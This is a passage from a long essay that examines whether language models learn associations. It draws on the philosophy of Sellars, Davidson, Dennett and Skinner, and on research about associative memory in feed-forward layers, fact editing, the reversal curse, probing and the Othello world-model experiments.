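People don't usually expect an association to be justified. If someone thinks of pepper on hearing "salt", we can sensibly ask what caused this, and the answer is that they have often heard the two words together. It would be odd to ask what justifies it, because they haven't claimed anything. But someone who believes that every table with salt also has pepper has made a claim, and a single table with salt but no pepper is a reason to give it up. Sellars's argument therefore applies directly to belief and knowledge, but not to association.

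Brandom's view could still bear on association indirectly, because philosophers often say that associations link concepts. If he is right that having a concept requires taking part in giving and asking for reasons, then a dog has no concepts, and so no associations between them. It seems better to say that a dog links something less demanding than concepts, and so can still have associations. The experiments on crickets, for example, gave evidence of an inner stand-in for water, and it would be strange if that evidence depended on whether crickets can justify anything.

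"Learn" also has more than one use. To learn that something is the case is to come to know it, so nobody can learn that Paris is in Germany. Learning to do something, or learning an association, doesn't require a truth to be known. A dog can learn to fear a harmless postman. The researchers invented the passage about joy and vermilion, so a model trained on it has not learned that people most often associate joy with that colour, but it may have learned to answer as if they did. Reasons are required mainly for "learn that", and it is a mistake to require them for every use of "learn".

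### Reasons as causes

We may also not have to choose between reasons and causes. In the 1950s, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that reasons could not be causes. They argued that a desire is logically connected to the action that would fulfil it, whereas a cause and its effect are logically independent.

Donald Davidson rejected this in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a man has two reasons to visit a rich aunt: he is fond of her, and he hopes to inherit her money. Either would make sense of the visit, but perhaps he goes only because of the money. Davidson explains this "because" by saying that his hope for the money caused the visit and his fondness did not. The logical connection between a desire and an action depends on how people describe them, and does not prevent one from causing the other. For example, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially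 true, but the fire still had a cause.

Causation alone is not enough, however, as Davidson showed with another example. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a companion hanging from his rope. This desire unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, and the companion falls. The desire caused what would fulfil it, but he did not let go for that reason. As in the coal cellar, the result came about in the wrong way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could define the right way in purely causal terms. He also thought that people can attribute beliefs and desires to someone only by finding that person broadly rational, a standard that has no counterpart in physics.

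If Davidson is right, every event in a reasoner's mind has causes, but having a reason can't be defined by any list of causes. A complete causal description of a language model would then not settle whether it has reasons. We would still have to judge whether its behaviour forms a rational pattern.

### Earning mental words or dropping them

Daniel Dennett thought that the use of mental words is justified by their success in predicting behaviour. As Shevlin (2026) summarises his view in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a system has beliefs and desires, roughly, if people can fruitfully explain its behaviour by attributing them to it. Dennett thought that these attributions work because they identify "real patterns" that people would otherwise miss, so he denied that beliefs were merely useful fictions.

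Dennett's view offers a simple reply to the story about the punch. Saying that someone wants an apple lets us predict that they will look in the kitchen and, if there is none, perhaps go to a shop, whereas saying that they want a punch lets us predict that they will go looking for a fight. This reply still relies on reasons, because an observer makes these predictions by asking what it would be rational for the person to do.

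Attributing an association can be justified in the same way, by the predictions it supports. If a dog has associated a metronome with food, we can predict that it will also salivate at Frolov's black square once the square has been paired with the metronome. Saying that a bent wire associates one thing with another adds no predictions to those a metallurgist could already make.

Critics think Dennett's standard is too generous, since it implies that a chess program has beliefs about its opponent's queen. Shevlin replies that such "beliefs" concern only one game, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people can put into words, and can combine them. Jerry Fodor makes a more fundamental objection, that beliefs are real inner states with a particular structure, so a system could behave just as if it had beliefs without having any.

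The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted to drop mental words instead. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he objected to the usual statement that Pavlov's dog associates the bell with food: "But it was Pavlov who associated them!" To associate is to join, Skinner argued, and all the dog does is begin to salivate. He wrote in *Science and Human Behavior* that Pavlov could drop "associates" and "expects" only once measurements of the stimulus, the response and the dog's past training fully accounted for its salivation. In *Why I Am Not a Cognitive Psychologist*, he called the appeal to cognitive states a diversion from changing the environments that shape behaviour.

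By Skinner's reasoning, the invented passage, not the model, associated joy with vermilion, and the model only began to produce a word. The functional definition of learning continues part of Skinner's programme but keeps the word "learning".

Noam Chomsky attacked the programme in a 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. In a laboratory, the stimulus may be a light and the response a press on a bar, and an experimenter can identify each without the other. Skinner applied the same words to speech. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky pointed out that the person might equally have said "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Hanging too low". Skinner could find a suitable property for each remark, but only after hearing it, so the stimulus could not be used to predict the remark. Choosing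 the right property also depends on guessing what the person noticed or thought. Chomsky concluded that "stimulus" and "response" had lost their objective laboratory meaning, and that Skinner was using them to restate ordinary mental descriptions less precisely.

This objection applies only in part to a language model. Researchers can specify the prompt and the response in advance, because the prompt is an exact string of tokens and the response is an exact set of probabilities. But a researcher who claims that joy now prompts "vermilion" also has to say which prompts are about joy. Questions about happiness, delight or the French *joie* may share few tokens, so the obvious way to group them is by meaning. The researcher then relies on the vocabulary of meaning that Skinner wanted to avoid, although the model may not rely on these meanings itself.

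### Debunking arguments about language models

People who deny that language models have minds often say the models are "just" predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, mental states are superfluous because training on human text already explains the output. In the second, something about the model's history or construction rules them out. For example, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

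To show that mental states are superfluous, a critic needs an explanation that is both incompatible with the mental one and better than it. "The model predicts the next token" is simpler, but it fits anything the model might write, so it does not predict which tests the model will pass. "The model can work out what other people believe" predicts success on new puzzles about belief, and failures would count against it. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the critic's argument has force against models' descriptions of their own experiences as evidence. Models learn from countless human descriptions of experience, which plausibly explains why they produce such descriptions, whether or not they have experiences.

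The version that rules out mental states is closer to Sellars and Brandom, since it makes meaning depend on taking part in exchanges with other speakers. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's intentions during training, and that critics rarely show that a particular history is necessary.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a related mistake, which is to infer that language models only predict tokens, and so cannot reason, because developers train them to predict the next token. This inference ignores later fine-tuning for other purposes and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. Some low-level facts do set limits. Millière and Buckner note that mathematicians can prove that the usual kind of language model cannot solve certain problems unless someone changes its design or how it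 produces answers. To rule out an ability, a critic therefore has to derive such a limit rather than say that the model "just" predicts tokens.

Other critics took some language models' failure on an altered riddle as evidence that the models could not reason. In the original riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, some models still gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a mistake people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. In both cases, a familiar question seems to prompt a learned answer too quickly.

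A failure of this kind may be evidence that a model does not reason, but it is hardly evidence that the model has no associations. Critics who say that a model "only associates" assume that it has associations, at least in some sense.

Shevlin also rejects the idea that a low-level description makes a mental one redundant. He relies on the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that descriptions of an information-processing system's purpose, procedure and physical parts complement one another. But Shevlin thinks that low-level facts can still rule out some mental attributions. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, yet many can work out how an object would look if rotated. Psychologists say that these people do the task without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin calls "mental imagery" a deep concept because it depends on how a system does something,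 whereas "belief" is shallower because it depends more on stable patterns of behaviour.

Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These might include how far a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in inference, and how much emotion it carries. A language model could score well on some dimensions and badly on others, and still differ greatly from a chess program.

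By this distinction, "association" is a deep term in philosophy, where it matters how one mental state leads to another. It is a shallow one in De Houwer's functional psychology, where only the effect of the pairing matters. A psychologist and a philosopher could therefore agree on every experimental result but disagree about whether the model has learned an association.

### Three meanings of one sentence

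LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that AI researchers and companies benefit from this sort of ambiguity. Many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. "Hallucination", for example, suggests a disturbed mind, but researchers use it for false or invented output. Speakers can gain attention from the everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when someone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and think it can happen without intent to deceive.

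They recommend more literal terms for talking to the public, with "parameter updates or inference-time adaptation" for "learning" and "statistical association or memorised text" for "knowledge". The first suggestion leaves out too much, because nearly all training updates a model's parameters (its weights), whether or not the model picks up what it was supposed to. The second replaces one ambiguous word with another. A statistical association between two words can be a fact about a body of text, in which they occur together more often than chance would predict, and a model could train on that text without picking up the association. Philosophers also use "association" for a link between mental states.

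Suppose a model is asked, in words that do not appear in the passage, what colour goes with joy. It gives "vermilion" a probability of 0.0001 before fine-tuning and 0.02 afterwards. As a technical claim, "the model learned to associate joy with vermilion" means only that training changed the weights and made this answer more likely. This 200-fold increase is enough to support that claim.

As a functional claim, the sentence means that the pairing of the two words caused the change. The unpaired control tests this by training a second copy on text that keeps the two words apart. If this copy reached 0.018, the pairing would account for only 0.002 of the first model's 0.02, and the functional claim would be mostly false even though the technical claim would still be true. If the second copy stayed near 0.0001, the functional claim would be well supported.

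As a mental claim, the sentence means that the model has one state representing joy and another representing vermilion, and that the first now activates the second. Even the best result from the second copy would not establish this, because the model might have linked strings of tokens without representing a feeling or a colour, or it might represent both and infer its answer.

A company would be glosslighting if it measured only the two probabilities, announced that its model had learned to associate a colour with an emotion, and then told critics that it had been talking about weights. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott addressed a similar habit among programmers, who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to use a meaningless name such as "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part understood anything. A researcher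 who called the change in the model G0034 could still show that the pairing of joy and vermilion had caused it, but would need further evidence to show that G0034 links representations of joy and vermilion.

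## What do the weights of a trained language model store?

Some of that evidence has to come from inside the model. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so if it has led a model to link joy with vermilion, the link must be in the weights. The usual mathematical account of how weights could hold such a link is the linear associative memory, which Teuvo Kohonen and others developed around 1970.

### A memory made from one matrix

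A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes further vectors from these. A linear associative memory stores pairs of vectors. One member of each pair, the key, serves as the cue, and the other, the value, is what the cue should bring back. The memory itself is a single matrix, W, which is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

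Each term is an outer product, a grid made by multiplying every number in a value v by every number in its key k. (The ᵀ means that the key is transposed, or written as a row.) To recall something, the model multiplies W by a query vector q:

Wq = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + …

The dot product k · q multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results, so it measures how similar they are. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the output as a weighted sum of the stored values, in which each value's weight is the similarity between its key and the query.

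Suppose that joy has the key (1, 0) and the value "vermilion", while calm has the key (0, 1) and the value "blue". The key for joy has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the key for calm, so a query about joy returns exactly "vermilion". If calm has the key (0.6, 0.8) instead, the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, and the query returns "vermilion" plus 0.6 of "blue". The answer is still right if the rest of the model picks the strongest value. But if hope also maps to "blue" and has the key (0.6, −0.8), the query returns "vermilion" plus 1.2 of "blue", and the model answers "blue".

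In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues call the wanted part of the output the signal and the rest cross-talk. The margin is the right value's score minus the highest score of any other value. If the vectors for the two colours do not overlap, the margins for joy in the three examples are 1, 0.4 and −0.2.

Cross-talk could explain why a model trained on the joy passage called sand vermilion. If the keys for two questions about colour overlap, the second key will partly retrieve whatever training attached to the first. The keys for questions about countries or jobs should overlap less with those for the passage, and Sun and colleagues found that "vermilion" became only slightly more likely in answers to those questions. If this explanation is right, a specific link to "vermilion" and a general tendency to say it may differ only in how many keys overlap and by how much.

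### What a training step adds

Nobody writes this matrix by hand in an ordinary language model, so training has to find it. Each number in W multiplies one entry of the key and adds the result to one entry of the output. If that output entry is too low by an amount e, the steepest way to reduce the squared error is to raise the number in proportion to e times the key entry. Doing this for the whole grid at once gives:

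change in W = learning rate × (v − Wk)kᵀ

The term in brackets is the error, which is the wanted value minus what the memory currently returns. A step of gradient descent therefore adds an outer product of the error and the key. Language models use a probability-based measure of error, but the step has the same form. Their error is the vector of the word that came next minus the average of all the words' vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. The rule for the French unit was a small part of this update.

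The formula for squared error is the Widrow–Hoff rule. If the key is a list of ones and zeros showing which signals were present, and the value is the single number L, then Wk is the combined strength of those signals and the formula becomes the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In *A learning perspective on the emergence of abstractions*, Milin, Tucker and Divjak (2020) attribute the match to Rescorla and Wagner's decision to compare the outcome with the total strength of all the signals, whereas earlier models had treated each signal separately.

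Correcting errors can remove cross-talk that simple adding leaves. Suppose W starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, and the model trains on joy and then on calm, with the overlapping keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). After the step on joy, calm already returns 0.6 of "vermilion", so the error for calm is "blue" minus 0.6 of "vermilion". Correcting it makes calm return "blue" exactly, but joy now returns 0.64 of "vermilion" and 0.6 of "blue". If training keeps alternating between the two, the errors shrink until each key returns only its own value. Training cannot fix the memory that also includes hope, because the key for joy is an even mixture of the keys for calm and hope, and any matrix that returns "blue" for both of those must also return "blue" for joy.

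The formula also shows why pairing matters. A training step changes the answer to a query only to the extent that the query overlaps with the key used in that step. Training on text that mentions vermilion in an unrelated context, with a key at right angles to the key for joy, therefore doesn't change the answer about joy. An unpaired control would in effect measure the overlap between the contexts. The formula gives an unusually exact structured causal account, but it treats the keys and values as fixed, while training a real model changes them too.

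### Finding and editing facts

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix.

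In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading these feed-forward layers as key-value memories. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) summarises the idea: the keys detect patterns in the text, and the values contribute to the probabilities of the next token. Later researchers applied this to facts, which they usually write as a subject, a relation and an object. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the United Nations headquarters, "is located in" and New York City. The key encodes both the subject and the relation, and the value encodes the object.

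In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a model stores such facts. They used causal tracing, which disrupts the model's processing of the subject and then restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. The decisive activations occurred in feed-forward layers near the middle of the model, as it processed the subject. They then changed individual facts by adding an outer product to the weights of one such layer, a method they named Rank-One Model Editing. It worked well on a standard test of model editing.

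The researchers had located the layer with causal tracing and changed the answer by editing its weights, but a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing does not indicate which layer is best to edit. An edit to one layer can override information in an earlier or later one, so it can change the model's answer without changing the weights that store the fact. Causal tracing still helped to show what the feed-forward layers do while the model processes a subject.

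Garcia and colleagues (2026) prove that any feed-forward layer of the usual kinds is exactly equivalent to an associative memory of its own inputs and outputs. They use the layer's first stage to turn each input into a set of features, correct for correlations among those features, and treat the results as keys and the layer's outputs as values. The proof requires enough example inputs to cover all the features, but it doesn't require the layer to have learned anything. It applies equally to a layer with random weights, whose "stored" values are whatever the layer happens to produce. The equivalence is a useful way to describe a layer, but it is not by itself evidence that training put associations there.

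Garcia and colleagues also use the idea to build memories without training. They choose the first-stage weights at random and compute the last matrix directly, as a sum of outer products of the values and the keys' features. If the item vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the number of weights needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best rate any method can achieve. A layer made this way needs about six to ten times as many weights as one trained by gradient descent.

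Attention in a transformer passes the layer a slightly noisy version of each key, so a margin barely above zero is not enough. In an experiment with an artificial recall task, a layer that already stored every fact helped the model little until its margin was well above zero. Garcia and colleagues also edited facts by replacing the whole layer. This changed the intended facts almost perfectly and left the others intact, while the best earlier methods scored as low as about 30% when 10% of the facts had to change.

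Such a layer holds mappings from keys to values, but it has not learned them. By De Houwer and Hughes's distinction, the researchers programmed it. Garcia and colleagues say they have not yet answered how ordinary pretrained models store facts.

### Answers inside the embeddings

In the accounts so far, the vectors for subjects and answers are taken as given, and any facts are stored in the matrices that connect them. But a token's initial vector, its embedding, is also a row of trained weights, so training could store the facts there. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how this would work.

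They consider N subjects and R relations, such as birthplace, occupation and language. Each relation pairs the subjects with answers at random, one to one. In the design they use for their proof, a subject's embedding consists of R blocks, and each block is the vector for one of the subject's answers. Every entry is 1 or −1. The relation in the question determines a penalty for each block, which is zero for the block the question asks about and at least 2 for the others. The feed-forward layer subtracts the penalty from each entry and from its negative, sets anything below zero to zero, and takes the difference between the two results. This leaves the requested block unchanged and turns every other block into zeros, so the layer only selects a block and contains no facts.

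The length of the embeddings in this design grows with R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to it. The design stores the facts in a different place from a lookup layer, but the total number of weights is similar because there is still one embedding for every subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations to see whether gradient descent would find a similar solution. The models memorised everything once each embedding had 128 numbers. When the researchers fixed the input embeddings at random values, so that only the rest of the model could learn, memorising 16 relations required 512 numbers per embedding. The design in the proof would need 1,153 for the same task, so training must have packed the answers more tightly than in separate blocks. A linear calculation could still recover each answer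 almost perfectly from a subject's trained embedding, even for subjects not used to fit it, but it did no better than chance from fixed random embeddings.

The transfer test is the most direct evidence about the feed-forward layer. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated new subject embeddings that would encode the new answers in the format the model had developed. If the layer had stored the original facts, its accuracy on the new ones should have been at chance, about one in 4,096. The researchers report substantial accuracy with no retraining. The same procedure gave accuracy near chance in the models with fixed random embeddings, where the facts had to be in the other weights. The test shows that the layer can select from facts it has never processed, but it doesn't show that the model could have acquired those facts by itself, since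 the researchers calculated the embeddings.

The errors of models that were too small are also consistent with this. With 48 numbers per embedding and 16 relations, a model answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's answer to a different relation, like naming a person's language when asked for their birthplace. About 0.4% of random errors would be of this kind. In a model with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of errors were.

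Full-size models probably combine selection with lookup. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained language models to predict an answer from the activations at the last token of a subject's name. They scored a probe 1 if it ranked the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For facts about people, the average score was 0.44 at the initial embeddings and 0.69 at the best later layer. So the embeddings already contain some of the information, and later layers add more, perhaps by lookup. The probes show only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it in this form.

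An experiment on fine-tuned facts found signs of both routes. *localizing finetuned information in transformers*, a LessWrong post, describes running a model with its fine-tuned weights at some tokens and its original weights at the others. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first name in a sentence was sometimes enough to recover the new fact, which suggests that those weights had enriched the name with information that the original model could extract. Using them only at the last token was also sometimes enough, so the model could look up the fact even when the name had not been enriched. Using them at both places recovered nearly the full effect of fine-tuning, and using them everywhere else recovered almost nothing.

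### How recall develops during training

Recent theory also describes the order in which a model learns the parts of a fact. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified transformer that has to give the right answer for each combination of subject and relation. When there are more subjects than relations, ordinary gradient descent learns what depends on the relation sooner than what depends on the subject, because each relation comes up more often in training than each subject. At this intermediate stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a capital, but not necessarily Paris. The ratio of the two learning times is roughly the square root of the ratio of subjects to relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, learning about subjects takes about twice as long.

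Early in training, the model in the colour example could become more likely to answer any question about colour with a colour from the training text, before it had linked that colour to joy. A test at that stage would show a general change in responsiveness, while a later test of the same model might show a specific link between the colour and joy.

The order depends partly on the method used to update the weights. Muon, which several developers of large models have adopted, evens out the size of the update across directions in a matrix. Li and colleagues show that this brings the ratio close to 1. Wang and colleagues had found that Muon also helps models learn rare facts, because common ones no longer dominate the updates. They trained a model with 160 million weights using either Muon or Adam, the usual method. Muon lowered the prediction error from 3.92 to 3.57. Using it only for the matrices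 that researchers treat as associative memories lowered the error almost as far, to 3.59, while using it only for the matrices that direct attention lowered it to 3.89. This fits the view that the memory matrices are sums of outer products, but the evidence is indirect, since other differences between the matrices might explain the result.

Much of this theory assumes that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and studies the first few steps of training with random, overlapping vectors. Vectors with fewer dimensions let a model of a given size store more facts, but they overlap more, so the model needs more examples to learn the same facts. Longer passages also make learning harder, because the model has to find the one informative token among more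 uninformative ones. With short passages, a model can use both its weights and its data as efficiently as possible, but with long passages it may have to use one of them less efficiently.

### Facts that run one way

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can usually say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) found that language models often cannot do this if their training text gave the fact in only one order. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name. Berglund and colleagues report a similar gap with real people for GPT-4, a leading model at the time.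 It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

The outer product makes this unsurprising. If W contains only the term that maps the key for joy to the value "vermilion", multiplying by W takes the model from joy to vermilion. Multiplying by the transpose of W would take it back, but a language model only uses its matrices forwards. To answer which emotion goes with vermilion, it needs another term, with a key for vermilion and a value for joy. Training on a passage that ends in "vermilion" creates no pressure to add that term, because the model never has to predict "joy" from "vermilion". *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) points out that the same asymmetry occurs even in linear regression, where the best formula for predicting y from x is not in general the best one for predicting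 x from y.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". "Bob is a plumber" does not imply that a plumber is Bob, so a model would be right not to reverse it.

More recent work treats the failure as a product of training order, not a fixed limit. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study of artificial facts, found that the failure does not come from an inability to understand inverse relations. Models trained on facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions.

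Models can even learn to reverse facts that they have seen in only one order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with a billion weights on 100 invented married couples. When they trained it only on questions asking for each wife's husband, it could not name any husband's wife. They then added questions whose answers contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice", and "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob". After this training, the model answered nearly half the reversed questions correctly. It answered nearly all of them correctly when the names were single tokens, but only about 10% when they were three tokens long.

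Ma and colleagues prove why this can work in a one-layer transformer. After training on only one order, the part of the matrix that would hold the reverse facts scores the right answer no higher than wrong ones. Fitting the extra questions requires other parts of the matrix to change, and the simplest matrix that fits all the data then scores the right reverse answers higher too. The proof assumes that "husband of" and "wife of" have exactly opposite vectors, which builds in some knowledge that one relation is the inverse of the other.

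A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may still store two separate one-way mappings. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Most of the facts appeared in both orders during training, but the test facts appeared in only one. On Berglund's invented celebrities, such a model correctly answered the reversed question for 86% of the test facts. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, the figure fell to zero. Evidently the model had to be trained to predict that name from the rest of the sentence.

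Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations for each fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a linear probe had trouble distinguishing such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. The results suggest that each direction has its own entry, although a linear probe could have missed a more complicated connection between the two. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses the same arrangement in a hand-built memory. For each pair of subject and answer, the memory has separate rows for recalling the answer, the relation and the subject.

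A one-way link can still be an association, since order also matters in conditioning and in people's associations. The reversal failure is better evidence against the claim that training a model on a statement is enough for it to know the fact and use it flexibly.

### What "association" means in this research

Garcia and colleagues define a set of facts as a mapping from keys to values. A layer stores a fact if, given the key, its output has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other value. This definition doesn't require the key to be about France or the value to be about Paris. In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, the "facts" are random pairings of arbitrary tokens, so they aren't about anything. The word "association" in this research therefore usually means a stored mapping from one vector to another.

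Philosophers who call an association a link between concepts also require both linked items to have content. But a stored fact is more specific than such an association. Someone who associates France with Paris thinks of Paris whenever France comes up, whatever the question. In a language model, the key normally depends on the relation as well as the subject, so France should bring up Paris for a question about its capital and French for a question about its language. The models that were too small, and gave a person's language when asked for their birthplace, behaved more like the philosophers' associative thinker than the models that answered correctly.

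Mathematical proofs show that a modest number of weights can hold many such mappings, and that similar keys interfere with one another in predictable ways. In some simplified models, gradient descent provably finds these mappings. These results depend on assumptions that real models satisfy only roughly, such as a single layer or vectors that stay fixed during training. Experiments on pretrained models can test how much the assumptions matter, but they can't give the mappings their content, because the labels "France" and "Paris" come from the researchers and every equation would stay the same without them.

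In the fine-tuned model, the key for "vermilion" may stand for joy or only for one sentence about joy, depending partly on which other texts produce a similar vector.

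## Can interventions inside a model show that a state represents something?

The key for "vermilion" could stand for joy or for one sentence about joy, depending on which texts produce it and how the rest of the model uses it. Researchers can investigate the first by recording a model's activations for thousands of texts, and the second by changing an activation in the middle of a computation and seeing how the output changes.

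### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about a text's language, they run the model on many French and English passages, record the layer's activations, and label each record "French" or "English". They train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone, and test it on new passages. The model's weights don't change.

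Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, shows how to put a number on the result. If half the passages are French, there is one bit of uncertainty about a passage's language before anyone looks at the activations. On average, the probe's loss (its prediction error, measured in bits) cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This sets a minimum for what the layer carries:

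information ≥ initial uncertainty − loss of the probe

A probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.9 bits about the language, but a high loss shows very little, because a different probe might achieve a lower loss.

A powerful probe could also infer the language on its own, from traces of the text that the model never uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt in which a cleverer person may be able to follow clues that you can't. Researchers therefore often prefer linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a number and add up the results. They can also use a check proposed by Hewitt and Liang, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. A probe that succeeds at this must be memorising, so its success with the real labels means little.

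Even a simple probe may pick up the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of the language model LLaMA to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right 72% to 97% of the time, but did much worse on negated versions of the same statements, and some fell below chance. They had apparently picked up a property that correlated with truth only in the original statements. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, warns that it is not obvious what researchers can conclude from a probe's success.

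Even a probe free of all these problems does not show that the model uses the information. A car's number plate, for example, may carry information about the car's age, but it doesn't affect how the car drives.

### Changing an activation

Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing that state and seeing how the output changes. Suppose they want to know whether a French unit helps a model continue "le chat" with "est". They run the model on "le chat" and record the probability of "est". Then they run it on "the cat" and record the unit's activity. Finally, they run "le chat" again, but replace the unit's activity with the value from "the cat" and let the later layers run as usual. If "est" becomes less likely, the unit's activity must have made the difference, because the later layers' other inputs were the same.

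Researchers can also set an activation to zero, or add a vector to a whole layer's activations. In every case they can repeat the run with and without the change, whereas Pavlov could not train the same dog twice from the same starting point. Yetman likens this ability to having a time machine.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Yetman notes that if a grease fire and a lightning strike would each have burned down a house, preventing one of them would not have saved it. Likewise, a model may have another way to produce "est" that works when the French unit is inactive.

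### The Othello network

The best-known experiment of this kind used the Othello network that Goldstein and Levinstein cite. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore does not directly give the colour of each square, but the colours are needed to work out which moves are legal.

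Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network of the type used in language models to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Its vocabulary was the 60 squares on which players can place discs. The researchers gave it no rules or picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

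They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Two-layer probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer of the trained network, and about 26% of the time on a network with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so even the random network carried some information about the board. The large gap between the two networks is better evidence than the low error rate alone.

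Li and colleagues chose one disc, such as a white one on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read it as black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unaltered activations from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer had already reversed the change. After the last adjustment, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the change would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered board.

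The researchers also tested a thousand boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The network made 0.06 errors per position on these, compared with 2.59 for its earlier predictions. It cannot have memorised what to do on these boards, because they could not occur in its training games.

Nanda and colleagues studied the same network again in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). As Yetman describes, they labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and linear probes then worked. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for "black" cannot account for that change. The researchers could also change the ownership of a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, and the predicted moves changed to match. Late in a game, however, the network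 often computed its move before it had computed the board state, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then.

These results partly answer Ramsey's complaint that many so-called representations are only switches, because the network seems to use its record of the board in place of the board itself. Changing one disc in that record changed which other squares the network treated as legal moves, so the later layers must have combined the state of that square with the states of others.

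### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Each criterion has its own test, and a model's response to French text can illustrate all three.

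If a probe can use a model's activations to distinguish French from English in new passages, the activations carry information about the language. This is only a correlation, so researchers can establish it without intervening on the model, although they have to decide what counts as French when they label the passages.

To test whether the model uses the information about French, researchers remove that information, leave the rest of the activations unchanged, and see whether the model gets worse at predicting the next word. It is difficult to remove all of the information, and difficult to leave everything else unchanged. The later layers may use information that one probe misses, so Harding requires every plausible probe to become less certain. One common method removes everything that a linear probe can find, but a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the information.

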